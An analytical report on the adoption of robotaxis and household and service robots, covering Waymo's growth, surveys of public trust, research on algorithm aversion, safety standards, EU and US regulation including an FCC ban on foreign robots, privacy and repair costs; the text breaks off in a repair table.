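Google started its self-driving car project, now the company Waymo, in 2009. In 2015 one of its cars carried a passenger on public roads in Austin without a driver, and in 2020 Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix. The 11-year wait was mostly due to the limits of the technology, so the years since 2020 are a better guide to how fast a potentially deadly service robot can spread once it works.

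By September 2026, Waymo was operating in 14 cities (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). Waymo doesn't publish the size of each city's fleet, but Bloomberg's estimates add up to at least 3,600 cars, with more than 1,200 in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix and only dozens in several newer cities (cited in Herger, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, 2026). In October, Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026).

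The best ride figures come from California, where companies have to report to a regulator. Waymo gave about 357,000 driverless rides a week there in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Its roughly 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles therefore averaged about 24 rides each per day. If cars elsewhere were equally busy, Waymo's national total would be a little over 600,000 rides a week. Herger's title gives 4 million a month, or about 920,000 a week. That looks high, because it would require around 37 rides per car per day.

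Local setup, permits and the supply of cars have set the pace of Waymo's expansion since 2020. Waymo starts in each city with a small fleet and a limited area, and has to arrange depots, charging and cleaning there. It also needs permission in many places. California's regulator did not let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco until 2023, and approved its expansion to 18 counties in August 2026. Waymo had also been fitting its equipment to an expensive electric Jaguar, which limited the supply of cars. In August 2026 it opened its new Ojai vans to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles (Washenko (2026), in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*).

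Setbacks also slow a company's whole fleet at once. Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in the spring and summer of 2026. Its weekly rides in California fell from about 330,000 at the April peak to an average of 288,000 in July and August, then recovered after it returned to the freeways. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, lost its California permit in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors later closed the service.

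The supply of cars may no longer be the main limit in California. Waymo's cars drove 47.9% of their miles there without a passenger in the third quarter, up from 41.1% in the second. Hubbard offers three possible explanations, but the data can't distinguish between them. The fleet may have been growing faster than demand, Waymo may have been preparing new areas, or cars may have been badly spread out after the freeway pause.

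Waymo's cars also still get help from people. Remote staff assisted stopped cars 161,824 times in California in the quarter, or about four times per 100 rides. On average, each car got help a little under once a day. That is slightly more often than the household robot in the earlier example would need an operator if it succeeded at 99% of steps. This has been reliable enough for a commercial service because a robotaxi can usually stop and wait, and the company that runs it pays for the help.

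Waymo's fleet is still tiny, at 3,600 cars. If it grew by 50% a year, the rate at which Waymo's rides grew in California, it would reach a million cars in about 14 years, or in about eight if it doubled every year. Expansion into new cities will probably keep national growth above California's for a while, but six years after the public launch, most Americans still live outside the areas Waymo serves.

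Sidewalk food-delivery robots show that low risk does not guarantee faster growth. Starship Technologies, founded in Estonia in 2014, began commercial deliveries in 2018 and still had fewer than 3,000 robots in 2025. The robots are light and move at walking pace, so a collision is unlikely to kill anyone. But unlike a robotaxi, which replaces the whole driver, a sidewalk robot replaces only the easiest part of a courier's trip. It carries one small order over a short distance, and the customer has to come outside to collect it. It also competes with bicycle couriers, who are cheap and can climb stairs. Some cities have restricted the robots, including San Francisco in 2017.

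### Customers, control and failures

The table compares the five main cases. The dates for wide use are approximate.

| Case | First in service | Wide use | Who had to do new work | Who controlled the system | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevators | About 1900 in small buildings, 1950 in busy offices | 1960s | Passengers | Each building's owner | The car stops and passengers ring an alarm |
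| Telephone exchanges | 1892; 1919 at AT&T | Late 1930s | Callers | AT&T, for most telephones | The caller dials again |
| Self-checkout | 1986 | 2000s | Shoppers | Each retailer | An employee helps, but theft is hard to spot |
| Care robots | 2010s for most types | About 2022 for sensors, not yet for lifting | Care workers | Nobody; homes bought separate devices | A resident may fall |
| Robotaxis | 2020 | Not yet | Almost nobody | Waymo, apart from the roads | The car usually stops, but a crash can kill |

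Customers complained when machines gave them new work, but that work doesn't explain the longest delays. Passengers learned to press buttons within a few years of getting elevators that worked well, and callers learned to dial. Robotaxi passengers have almost nothing to learn, yet robotaxis are not spreading especially fast. New work for employees may be a bigger obstacle, because employees can sometimes avoid it. Callers had to dial once their exchange converted, but a care worker in a hurry could leave the lifting machine in the corridor.

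Control by one firm had mixed effects. AT&T could change the telephones, numbers and exchange in a small city overnight, which thousands of separate companies would have struggled to coordinate. But its reluctant management also held back adoption in most of the country for about thirty years. Waymo's control of its cars has been more clearly useful, because it can keep them away from roads they can't handle and take them all off the freeways at once.

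Telephone exchanges were among the slowest services to automate, even though a wrong number does almost no harm. Dangerous failures do seem to slow adoption. Waymo has expanded in small steps, and one accident was enough to stop Cruise.

Much of the delay in the older cases disappears if we count from when the machine could do the hard version of the job. The elevators of 1900 worked only in quiet buildings, and the switches of 1892 were best suited to small towns. The number of elevator operators fell by half about 17 years after the first operatorless elevator in a large office, in 1950. Dial service reached half of AT&T's network about 18 years after the company's first dial telephones, in 1919. These are different measures from only two cases, and a depression slowed the telephone conversion. Still, they suggest that the switch to machines can take nearly two decades to get halfway, even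 after the machines are good enough and save money.

Hotel and restaurant chains could adopt capable robots faster than AT&T automated its telephone exchanges, because they would have less equipment to replace and could limit the robots to certain rooms. Private homes would probably adopt them more slowly than the chains, because the owner has to learn to manage the robot and the manufacturer has no control over the stairs, children or pets.

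## Whether people trust and accept automated service

Elevator passengers and telephone callers got used to automated service within a few years. Almost nobody has lived with a capable robot yet, so the evidence on whether people would accept one comes mainly from surveys, experiments, and how people treat robotaxis.

### Robots in homes, shops and care

The consulting firm Altman Solon surveyed more than 1,000 American consumers for *Humanoid Home Robots* (2025) and found that 65% were interested in owning an advanced home robot. Only half felt comfortable with the idea of a humanoid in their home, and a quarter would not buy a home robot at any price.

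Americans were much warier in June 2018, when the Brookings Institution surveyed 2,021 adult internet users. 16% felt comfortable with robots in their homes and 61% felt uncomfortable, according to Futurism's *Poll Shows Americans Shun Physical Robots But Welcome Smart Home Assistants*. The two surveys used different questions and samples, so we can't tell how much attitudes changed. But the rise from 16% to half is so large that people probably did become more comfortable with robots.

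People object less to robots they don't have to deal with. In a 2026 survey by the advisory firm Breakwater Strategy and the pollster YouGov, most Americans said they would be comfortable with robots in a grocery store's stock room or loading dock, but only 39% said the same about robots at self-checkout (Capelouto, 2026, *Americans worry robots will take jobs, but not theirs*). People would probably also accept robots more readily in a restaurant's kitchen than in its dining room. If so, public opinion would do little to delay robots that wash dishes or clean at night.

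Care is the least popular use. Hexagon, an automation company, commissioned a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. For heavy lifting, 68% chose a robot over a person, and 54% did for carrying and delivering. But respondents consistently resisted robots in care roles, according to Compare the Cloud's *Hexagon study finds 86% of adults want clear robot rules*. A care worker's day includes a lot of lifting and carrying, so people might answer differently about the same robot depending on whether the question mentions a patient. The European Commission's *Paper on public perception of robots in healthcare* (2024) describes a survey of around 1,000 EU citizens, who accepted robots less when the patients seemed more vulnerable.

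The robot's shape also matters, but its effect depends on the job. In *Attitudes towards Humanoid Robots for In-Home Assistance*, Radka, Layne and Cakmak showed 40 online participants AI-generated pictures of robots helping older people. For each task, participants chose between a humanoid and a robot built for that task.

| Task | Humanoid | Special-purpose machine | Either | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
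| Dressing | 22 | 13 | 2 | 3 |
| Cooking | 17 | 9 | 11 | 3 |
| Eating | 17 | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| Laundry | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Managing medicines | 13 | 23 | 4 | 0 |
| Climbing stairs | 10 | 28 | 2 | 0 |
| Getting around | 9 | 27 | 3 | 1 |
| Vacuuming | 8 | 25 | 5 | 2 |

Humanoids did worst against familiar products such as the robot vacuum, the stairlift and the motorized wheelchair. They did best at jobs like dressing and cooking, which few machines on sale can do. In a second study with 36 other people, 58% preferred special-purpose robots overall, and about one in five found humanoids unacceptable.

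Altman Solon's respondents, by contrast, strongly preferred humanoid designs, especially soft-looking ones. They were choosing one robot for many chores, which probably explains much of the difference. Neither group had to pay for eight machines or find space for them.

Disabled people might gain the most from a capable robot, but some of them strongly oppose the idea. Cakmak asked a panel of people with experience of assistive robots about humanoids, and none of them wanted one. One panelist told PC Gamer it would have to be "100 percent safe because I cannot escape it".

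### The Eurobarometer surveys

The European Union's Eurobarometer surveys give the best record of how attitudes to robots changed. In 2012, 2014 and 2017, interviewers visited people at home and described a robot as a machine, such as a robot cleaner or a factory co-worker, that can help with everyday tasks "without constant guidance or instruction". They then asked people for their general opinion of robots and how comfortable they would feel with particular uses. Gnambs and Appel, in *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, combined the answers of 80,396 people in 27 countries.

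| Average score, from 0 (most negative) to 9 (most positive) | 2012 | 2014 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots in general | 6.2 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| A robot assisting you at work | 5.1 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| Robots as help and company for elderly or infirm people | – | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| A robot performing a medical operation on you | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Travelling in a driverless car | – | 2.7 | 2.9 |

Europeans became less positive about robots in general and much less positive about robots at work, but slightly more positive about driverless cars. Gnambs and Appel suggest that people notice a technology's benefits while it is far off and its drawbacks as it gets closer to use, but driverless cars were getting closer too. Worry about jobs would fit these changes better, although white-collar workers were only slightly more positive than blue-collar workers.

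A 2024 Eurobarometer survey found that more than six in ten Europeans thought robots and AI were good for society, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025). Views of the latest digital technologies had become less positive over the previous seven years. Because the question combined robots with AI, its results can't be added to the table.

People who had used robots liked them more. In 2012, 88% of them had a positive view, against 68% of everyone else and 70% overall (European Commission, 2012). These figures imply that about one person in ten had used a robot. By 2014 more people had used one, but the overall share with a positive view had fallen to 64% (Robohub, *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU but declining*). Even if using a robot accounted for the entire 20-point gap, the overall share would rise by only two points if another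 tenth of the population used one. News about robots can easily have a larger effect while so few people have used one.

### Algorithm aversion and appreciation

Psychologists have studied how people choose between machines and humans in more controlled conditions, mostly using software that gives advice. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to make predictions, such as how well business students would do based on their applications. Some participants first saw how accurate a statistical model's predictions were. Everyone then chose whether to stake a bonus on the model or on a human forecaster, often themselves.

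In one experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, roughly two-thirds of people who had not seen a model perform chose it over a human, compared with about a quarter of those who had. People avoided the model even after seeing it beat the human. They also lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistake, according to the study's abstract, quoted in Agile Brand Guide's *Algorithmic aversion*. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

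Four years later, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found the opposite, which they called algorithm appreciation. Participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice, and could then revise their answer. Everyone got the same advice, but some heard that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Logg and colleagues measured how far each participant moved towards the advice:

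$$w=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

Someone who guesses 160 pounds, gets advice of 180 and settles on 169 has moved 45% of the way toward the advice, which is a w of 0.45. The average w was about 0.45 when the advice seemed to come from an algorithm and 0.30 when it seemed to come from people.

The two results are compatible because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Their preference for it weakened when they had to choose between its estimate and their own, and it was weaker among experts. Both conditions apply to a homeowner deciding whether to let a robot fold the laundry.

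Noah Castelo, Maarten Bos and Donald Lehmann found in 2019 that people trusted algorithms less for tasks they considered subjective, such as recommending a romantic partner, than for tasks they considered objective, such as analysing data. Describing a task as more objective raised people's trust in an algorithm to do it. If this carries over to robots, people should accept a robot that restocks shelves more readily than one that comforts a patient.

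Researchers have since combined hundreds of such experiments. They usually express the results as Cohen's d, the difference between the average responses to a machine and to a human, divided by the standard deviation s, which measures how much people's responses vary:

$$d=\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{machine}}-\bar{x}_{\text{human}}}{s}$$

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) found a small average preference for humans over machines (d = −0.21) across 440 results from 76,142 people. At that size, a randomly chosen rating of a machine would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a human about 44% of the time. The aversion to machines was smaller in more realistic studies and had almost disappeared in the most recent years. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) also found a small, shrinking aversion, using 287 results from over 119,000 people.

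Another analysis, covering 163 studies, found that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and see no need for personal treatment. When either condition was missing, people preferred humans (d = −0.50). MIT's *How we really judge AI* presents this as a way to reconcile the 2015 and 2019 results. Housework meets the second condition fairly well, but home robots do not yet meet the first.

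The evidence doesn't settle whether a physical body makes people more or less willing to use a machine. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to AI with a physical body, but in the analysis of 163 studies, people appreciated robots more than software. Few of the experiments lasted long enough to show what people do after weeks with a robot that makes frequent mistakes.

### Fear of self-driving cars, and use of them

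Robotaxis allow a comparison between what people say and what they do. The American motoring organization AAA has asked drivers about self-driving cars for years, and these are the shares who said they were afraid to ride in one:

| Early 2017 | December 2017 | April 2018 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 63% | 73% | 55% | 68% | 66% | 61% |

Fear of self-driving cars rose in early 2018 after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian (Korosec, 2018, *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn*). It rose again in 2023, according to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*. FI Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) reported that the share of drivers who were afraid fell from 66% to 61%, but the drop could be chance. Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* gives a margin of error of 4.4 points for 2025, so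 the margin for a difference between two such surveys is about six points.

Other surveys also show no clear rise in acceptance. The AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers had become less comfortable with robotaxis and driverless private cars, but more comfortable with automated trains. In November 2026, YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* reported that 73% of Britons felt uneasy about driverless cars, the highest share in any country surveyed.

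Survey answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults how comfortable they would feel in a driverless car, and 71% answered "not too" or "not at all" (Bishop, *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, 2026). When Marist asked in July 2025 how likely people were to try a service such as Waymo if they could, only 56% said they were unlikely to (Marist Poll, *Self-Driving Taxis, October 2025*, 2025). Some people would evidently try a ride that made them uncomfortable.

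Poll results differ even on what people have already done. In October 2025, Gallup found that 10% of adults had ridden in a driverless car (James, *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*). Four months later, Pew's figure was 5%. The true share can't have halved in that time, so some of Gallup's respondents may have counted cars with driver assistance.

In Pew's survey, 40% of people who had already ridden in a driverless car felt extremely or very comfortable with the idea, against only 5% of people who had never tried it. But people choose whether to ride, and those who were already comfortable may have been more likely to try it. Riders who were this comfortable made up only 2% of all adults, while nearly 5% of adults were this comfortable without ever having ridden. If the most comfortable people were the first to book, that could explain the whole gap, even if riding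 changed no one's mind.

A study by the market research firm J.D. Power (2024) found that 76% of robotaxi riders were confident in self-driving vehicles, compared with 20% of the public who had not ridden. Among people who lived in robotaxi cities but had not ridden, the share was 34%. That is 14 points higher than the public's, even though the keenest residents had probably already tried a robotaxi, which should have lowered the figure for the rest. People in cities such as San Francisco may have liked new technology more to begin with, but seeing the cars every day probably reassured some of them.

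Parents show a similar difference. InsideEVs reported that in a 2026 survey, about 30% of parents in Waymo's service areas said they would let their children ride in a robotaxi, compared with 12% elsewhere.

Many riders also seem to come back. The University of Southern California surveyed 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County in spring 2026, and 5% had used a driverless ride service in the past year, which corresponds to roughly 385,000 adults countywide (*USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026)). Waymo gave about 240,000 rides a week in California around the middle of that year. If Los Angeles had 43% of the rides, its present share of the cars, those adults averaged about 14 rides each that year. Visitors took some of the rides and a few regulars may account for many of the others, so the typical user probably took far fewer.

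Robotaxi use can grow quickly while most people remain afraid of robotaxis, because a service needs only enough willing customers to keep its cars busy. Waymo's California rides grew by 50% in a year. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened in 2026 while more of them considered using it. Sales of the first few million household robots will likewise depend more on the keenest 5% of families than on average opinion. Average opinion will matter later, because it affects how large a share of families can eventually own one.

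### Why purchase intentions overstate sales

People can tell a survey they want a robot without having to pay for it, find space for it or persuade the rest of the family. They also tend to imagine a robot that works well, and someone who is "interested" may not intend to buy for ten years. Vicki Morwitz, Joel Steckel and Alok Gupta compared stated intentions with later sales and found in 2007 that intentions predicted sales less well for new products than for existing ones, and less well over long periods than short ones. Both limitations apply to surveys about a first household robot.

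Most of the interest in home robots disappears when a price is attached. In Altman Solon's survey, 65% were interested in a home robot, but 69% would not pay more than $5,000 and only about 5% would pay $10,000 or more. 1X's NEO costs $20,000. Five percent of American households would be nearly 7 million homes, compared with the 10,000 preorders 1X received in five days. If one in five of those willing households bought a robot at $10,000, 1% of households would own one, which is below the 1.7% at which past household products took off on average.

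The answers may also be too low. Most of Altman Solon's respondents expected a robot to save them six hours a week or less, and most would pay no more than $14 for each hour saved. Six hours a week at $14 an hour comes to about $4,400 a year, which is close to the highest price most of them would pay for the robot, so they were in effect asking for it to pay for itself in about a year. If the robot lasted five years, with the interest and repair costs assumed earlier for NEO, the same saving would justify a price of about $15,600. Advertising, rental plans or a neighbour's good experience could persuade some of them to count the savings from later years.

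A 2018 Brookings survey turned out to be a fair guide to how many people would get robot vacuums. Gizmodo's *Survey* reported that 20% of respondents were interested in getting a cleaning robot and 68% were not. Between 10% and 20% of American homes now have a robot vacuum. But robot vacuums were already on sale for a few hundred dollars in 2018, so respondents had a good idea of what they were being offered.

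### Four meanings of trust

Someone who says they don't trust a robot may doubt that it works, fear that it will injure them, dislike being watched, or prefer a person. A robot can rate poorly on one of these concerns and better on another. In the Los Angeles survey, only 9% of residents rated driverless cars as safe from crashes, the lowest share for any form of transport. But 23% thought them safe from harassment or crime, compared with 17% for Uber or Lyft rides with a driver.

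Using a machine that works can make people more confident that it works. A robotaxi passenger usually sees a trip go well. But in the earlier example, a home robot that gets 99% of steps right would fail a chore about every two days. Its owner would see repeated mistakes, like those that made Dietvorst's participants give up on the model. In a later experiment, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its predictions, even slightly. Owners might likewise stay confident in a robot for longer if they could correct it.

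Fear of injury also seems to fall with experience, but almost all the evidence comes from robotaxi surveys that compare different people. A single uneventful ride can calm a passenger, though it is almost no evidence about a risk as rare as a fatal crash. The fear can return after an accident, as it did in 2018. Fear should be weaker for robots that work away from people. In *Toward Acceptable Domestic Robots*, Young, Hawkins and colleagues contrast the Roomba, which its owner can start and walk away from, with RI-MAN, a Japanese robot designed to lift and carry people, which could hurt someone by dropping them. A family might let a robot do the laundry for years before letting it help a grandparent out of bed.

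There is little evidence that people get used to being watched by a robot. Privacy was among the main concerns in both Altman Solon's survey and Radka's studies. Robotaxis are a poor guide to how people would feel at home, because passengers spend only a few minutes in a car that belongs to someone else, whereas a home robot could see bedrooms, medicines and children every day. A stranger may also be looking through NEO's cameras. Owners could even become more uneasy over time if they discover how much their robot records. Monash University plans to study about 18 Australian households with home robots for three to five months each, which may show whether owners' feelings change.

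Some people would prefer a human even if the machine were perfect. In a March 2026 survey of 2,081 Americans, 53% were unwilling to use a robotaxi, and 42% would still refuse if it were completely safe, according to hi-tech.ua's *Robotaxis still not mainstream*. The 42% probably includes some people who were still afraid, since they may not have believed a car could be completely safe. In other situations, people prefer to have nobody there. Among women in Los Angeles, 21% thought driverless rides were safe from harassment, compared with 13% for rides with a driver. Some families might choose a robot over a cleaner for a similar reason.

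No good study shows that experience with robots weakens people's preference for human carers. Europeans were about as uncomfortable with robots helping the elderly in 2017 as in 2014, but few had encountered one. A hotel can keep a receptionist for guests who want to talk to someone while robots clean the corridors. A care home could likewise use robots for laundry and deliveries, but washing or feeding a resident also provides a large part of that person's human contact for the day.

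## Safety approval, liability, privacy and repair

A family that wants a robot and can afford one still needs a company that can legally sell it and someone to repair it. Neither the United States nor the European Union normally requires a government agency to approve a home robot's safety before it goes on sale. The strictest rule in force at the end of 2026 is an American one about where robots are made.

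### Why a balancing robot is hard to certify

Most industrial machines can be made safe by cutting the power. When someone presses the emergency stop, brakes lock the joints and the machine stays where it is. A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so cutting the power makes it fall.

The energy of the fall is E = mgh, where m is the robot's mass, g is gravitational acceleration and h is how far its centre of gravity drops. With a drop of 0.8 metres, 1X's 30 kg NEO would release about 235 joules, as much as a 5 kg dumbbell dropped from nearly five metres, though NEO's soft body would spread the impact. An 80 kg humanoid would release about 630 joules with the same drop. If NEO lost power while leaning five degrees and fell like a rigid pole, it would reach the floor in about 1.2 seconds. A healthy adult might step aside in that time, but a toddler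 or someone with a walking frame probably couldn't.

A safer response is for the robot to sit or kneel under its own power, but then the battery, sensors, motors and balance software all become safety equipment that must work when something else has gone wrong. Safety controls on industrial robots typically must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the 3/N rule used earlier for flawless attempts, proving that through testing alone would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. Agility's Digit robots have worked 65,000 hours in total. Engineers usually avoid such long tests by calculating the failure rate of simple, duplicated parts, but that calculation is hard to do for a neural network that keeps a robot upright.

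A large fleet would gather the evidence quickly. Ten thousand home robots working three hours a day would log 3 million hours in 100 days. However, their owners would be the test subjects, and a major update to the balance software would restart the count.

A robot with a wide, heavy wheeled base stays upright when it loses power. It can't climb stairs, but hotels and care homes have lifts, so for several years wheeled robots could be easier to approve as safe there than legged ones.

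### Three voluntary standards

Three safety standards matter most for robots in homes and services. ISO, the international standards organization, writes two of them, and the American testing company UL developed the third.

| Standard | Robots covered | Work began | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | Service robots in homes and businesses | November 2021, for the revision | 2014 edition in use, revision awaiting approval |
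| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public | July 2025 | Committee draft |
| UL 3300 | Service, communication, information, education and entertainment robots | August 2020 | Published April 2025 |

All three are voluntary, so a company can sell a robot without following them. But following a recognized standard makes it easier to show that a product meets the law, and retailers, insurers or corporate customers may require it.

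The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covered "personal care robots", including mobile servants and machines that carry people. The new edition covers personal and commercial use and sets requirements for physical contact with people, according to ISO's page *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*. Work on the revision began in November 2021, according to *Robotics*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. ISO registered the final draft in July 2025, according to the Serbian standards body ISS. The new edition was still unpublished in September 2026, almost five years after work began (Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026)).

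ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill a gap in existing standards, which its proposers described in a document hosted by the British trade association MTA. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't apply to industry. *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, by Novanta, a sensor and motor maker that takes part in the working group, gives a three-year timetable from July 2025, so the standard would be published in mid-2028.

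Even then, the new standard won't apply to homes, hotel corridors or shops. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It also leaves out robots whose movement an operator fully controls. A company that sold the same humanoid to families and warehouses, as 1X plans to do with NEO, would therefore have to work with two standards.

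UL issued the first outline of UL 3300 in August 2020 (UL, 2020) and the full standard in April 2025 (ANSI, *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots*, 2025). At the end of 2025, the US workplace safety agency OSHA recognized UL as a tester for it (PolicyRisk, 2025). The first robot for public spaces that UL certified was Simbe's Tally, which drives around supermarkets scanning shelves. IMPO's *Safety Group Gives First Certification to Customer-Facing Robot* lists tests for fire, electric shock and safe movement. Tally has no arms and doesn't balance on legs, so its certificate is a poor guide to how long it would take to certify a humanoid that handles hot pans.

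China is planning standards on a larger scale. Its industry ministry has proposed at least 100 for humanoids by 2028, including standards for testing and safety, according to People's Daily Online's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). In the United States, Agility's chief executive, Peggy Johnson, has urged the government to rely on voluntary, industry-led standards. Agility would benefit because it could help write them.

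### European law

The EU's new Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. A manufacturer must assess its machine's risks, reduce them and declare that the machine complies. It can do this itself for most machines, but an independent body must assess software that performs a safety function and has "self-evolving" behaviour based on machine learning. It isn't settled whether that includes a model that stops learning before the robot goes on sale. The regulation also exempts electrical household appliances that other EU safety laws cover, and some makers may argue that a home robot is one.

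According to a guide summarized by Le Fil Robotique, none of five ISO texts on the safety of humanoids and legged robots had been published. From January, makers will therefore have to prove that a walking robot is safe without a finished standard written for it. This is legal, but it will take more engineering work and more argument with assessors.

The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the EU market after 9 December 2026. Injured people have to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive counts software as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for a faulty update or for failing to supply a security update. If the technology is so complex that proving a defect would be excessively difficult, a court can presume one. When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim against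 the importer. These rules add to the cost of selling a robot, but they don't require companies to get permission first.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The second date applies to AI built into products that other safety laws regulate, so these duties are unlikely to delay an ordinary home robot before then. The postponement doesn't affect the Machinery Regulation.

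### American law and the rule on foreign robots

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission doesn't approve home robots in advance. Companies have to report serious hazards to it, and it can seek a recall. Peloton recalled its Tread+ treadmill in May 2021 after a child died and dozens of other people were hurt, and took about two years to get the commission's approval for a rear guard that fixed the problem. A home robot that injured children could be off the market for about as long.

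Injured people can also sue under state law. In most states, a manufacturer is liable for a product that left the factory with a defect, even if the company was careful. Claims about a bad design are harder to win, because the injured person often has to show that a safer design was practical. If a robot's remote operator dropped a pan on someone, the case would be more like suing a cleaning company for an employee's mistake.

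The rule most likely to stop sales concerns national security. On 28 July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission, which authorizes nearly all devices that use radio, added foreign-produced advanced robots to a list of equipment it won't authorize. The ban applies to robots made in any foreign country, though many people had expected a limit on Chinese robots (FCC (2026)). It covers only new models, so those already authorized can stay on sale, and people can keep using robots they own, according to the agency's fact sheet (FCC (2026)).

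The ban applies to mobile ground robots that weigh more than 4.4 pounds, including any dock, and have a sensor, control software and a data connection of at least 200 kilobits per second. It covers humanoids, delivery robots and most robot vacuums. Techlicious' *The US Just Banned Your Next Robot Vacuum and Lawn Mower* points out that it also affects the home robots that the Korean companies Samsung and LG have been demonstrating.

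A robot counts as American only if it is made in the United States and American parts account for more than 65% of its component costs, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029 (Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026)). If a humanoid's parts cost $17,000 in 2030, as Bank of America projects, its maker could spend less than $4,250 on foreign ones. Few American companies could meet that limit soon, because so many gears and motors come from Asia. But the same provision waives the parts test for commercial off-the-shelf goods, according to Tom's Hardware's *FCC robot ban covers any ground robot over 4.4 pounds*. If that waiver covers mass-market home robots, their makers would only have to manufacture them in the United States. 1X, which has a factory in California, would then have a large advantage over its Chinese rivals.

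Foreign makers can ask the Department of War for an exemption until 1 January 2028. The first went to four Husqvarna lawn mowers on 9 September, six weeks after the ban began. Applicants must disclose their ownership and suppliers and submit a plan for manufacturing in the United States, according to Vacuum Wars' *FCC Grants First Conditional Approvals for Foreign-Produced Robots* (2026). Husqvarna is Swedish and its mowers don't film inside people's homes, so its quick approval is weak evidence that a Chinese humanoid would be exempted.

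Nearly all humanoids now come from China, so if the ban lasts, American households could wait longer than others for cheap robots, even though they have more money to spend.

### Cameras and remote operators

A home robot needs cameras to find the laundry, and those cameras also record whoever is in the room. In 2022 MIT Technology Review obtained 15 leaked images taken by development versions of the Roomba, including one of a woman on a toilet. The robots took the pictures in 2020, and contract workers in Venezuela, who were labelling the images to train software, shared them in online groups. iRobot, the Roomba's maker, said the robots weren't models on sale and the people testing them had agreed to send it their data.

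1X's main safeguards concern its live operators. An operator can't take over a NEO without the owner's approval, the owner can mark areas of the home that NEO must not enter under remote control, and 1X can blur people in the operator's view. These measures would not have stopped the Roomba leak, which happened when other workers later handled the recorded images. To prevent such a leak, a company would have to keep fewer recordings, blur them before storage or do more of the processing inside the robot. 1X wants data from customers' homes to improve NEO, which limits how far it can take these steps.

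Hackers are another danger. Sidley reported that the US government justified its ban on foreign robots partly by citing a security flaw that had exposed camera feeds and floor plans from thousands of household robots earlier in 2026. Researchers have paid less attention to hacking than to collisions and falls. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life*, reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety.

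The owner's consent also doesn't cover everyone in the home. Guests, cleaners and children may not know that an operator is watching. About a dozen US states generally require everyone in a private conversation to agree to being recorded, and EU data law applies to a company that collects images of visitors. In a care home, staff would need consent from residents, some of whom have dementia and can't give it.

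Privacy rules are therefore more likely to limit where a robot works than to keep it off the market. A family could let operators see the kitchen but not the bedrooms. The robot then couldn't make the beds if it needed an operator for most jobs, but the restriction would hardly matter if it needed one only every few days.

### Insurance, repair and failed companies

Insurance would be cheap if robots rarely injured people. If one robot in 10,000 caused a serious injury each year and the average claim was $1 million, insurers would need to collect at least $100 a year per robot. At one in 1,000, they would need $1,000, or about a sixth of NEO's yearly rent. Nobody knows the true rate yet. Even if 10,000 robots went a year without causing a serious injury, the 3/N rule would show only that the rate was below about three in 10,000, so early premiums will probably include a margin for this uncertainty.

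Hotels and restaurants could have more trouble getting liability insurance. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in business liability policies. A business whose robot used generative AI would have to check whether its insurer had adopted these exclusions.

A humanoid also has many parts that can break. If it has n joints and each has a probability q of failing in a year, the chance that it needs at least one repair is

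$$P=1-(1-q)^n$$

The table assumes 60 joints, including the fingers, and a technician who can do 1,000 repairs a year.

| Chance that a joint fails in a year | Robots needing a repair | Repairs per robot per year | Technicians for a million robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% | 0.06 | 60 |
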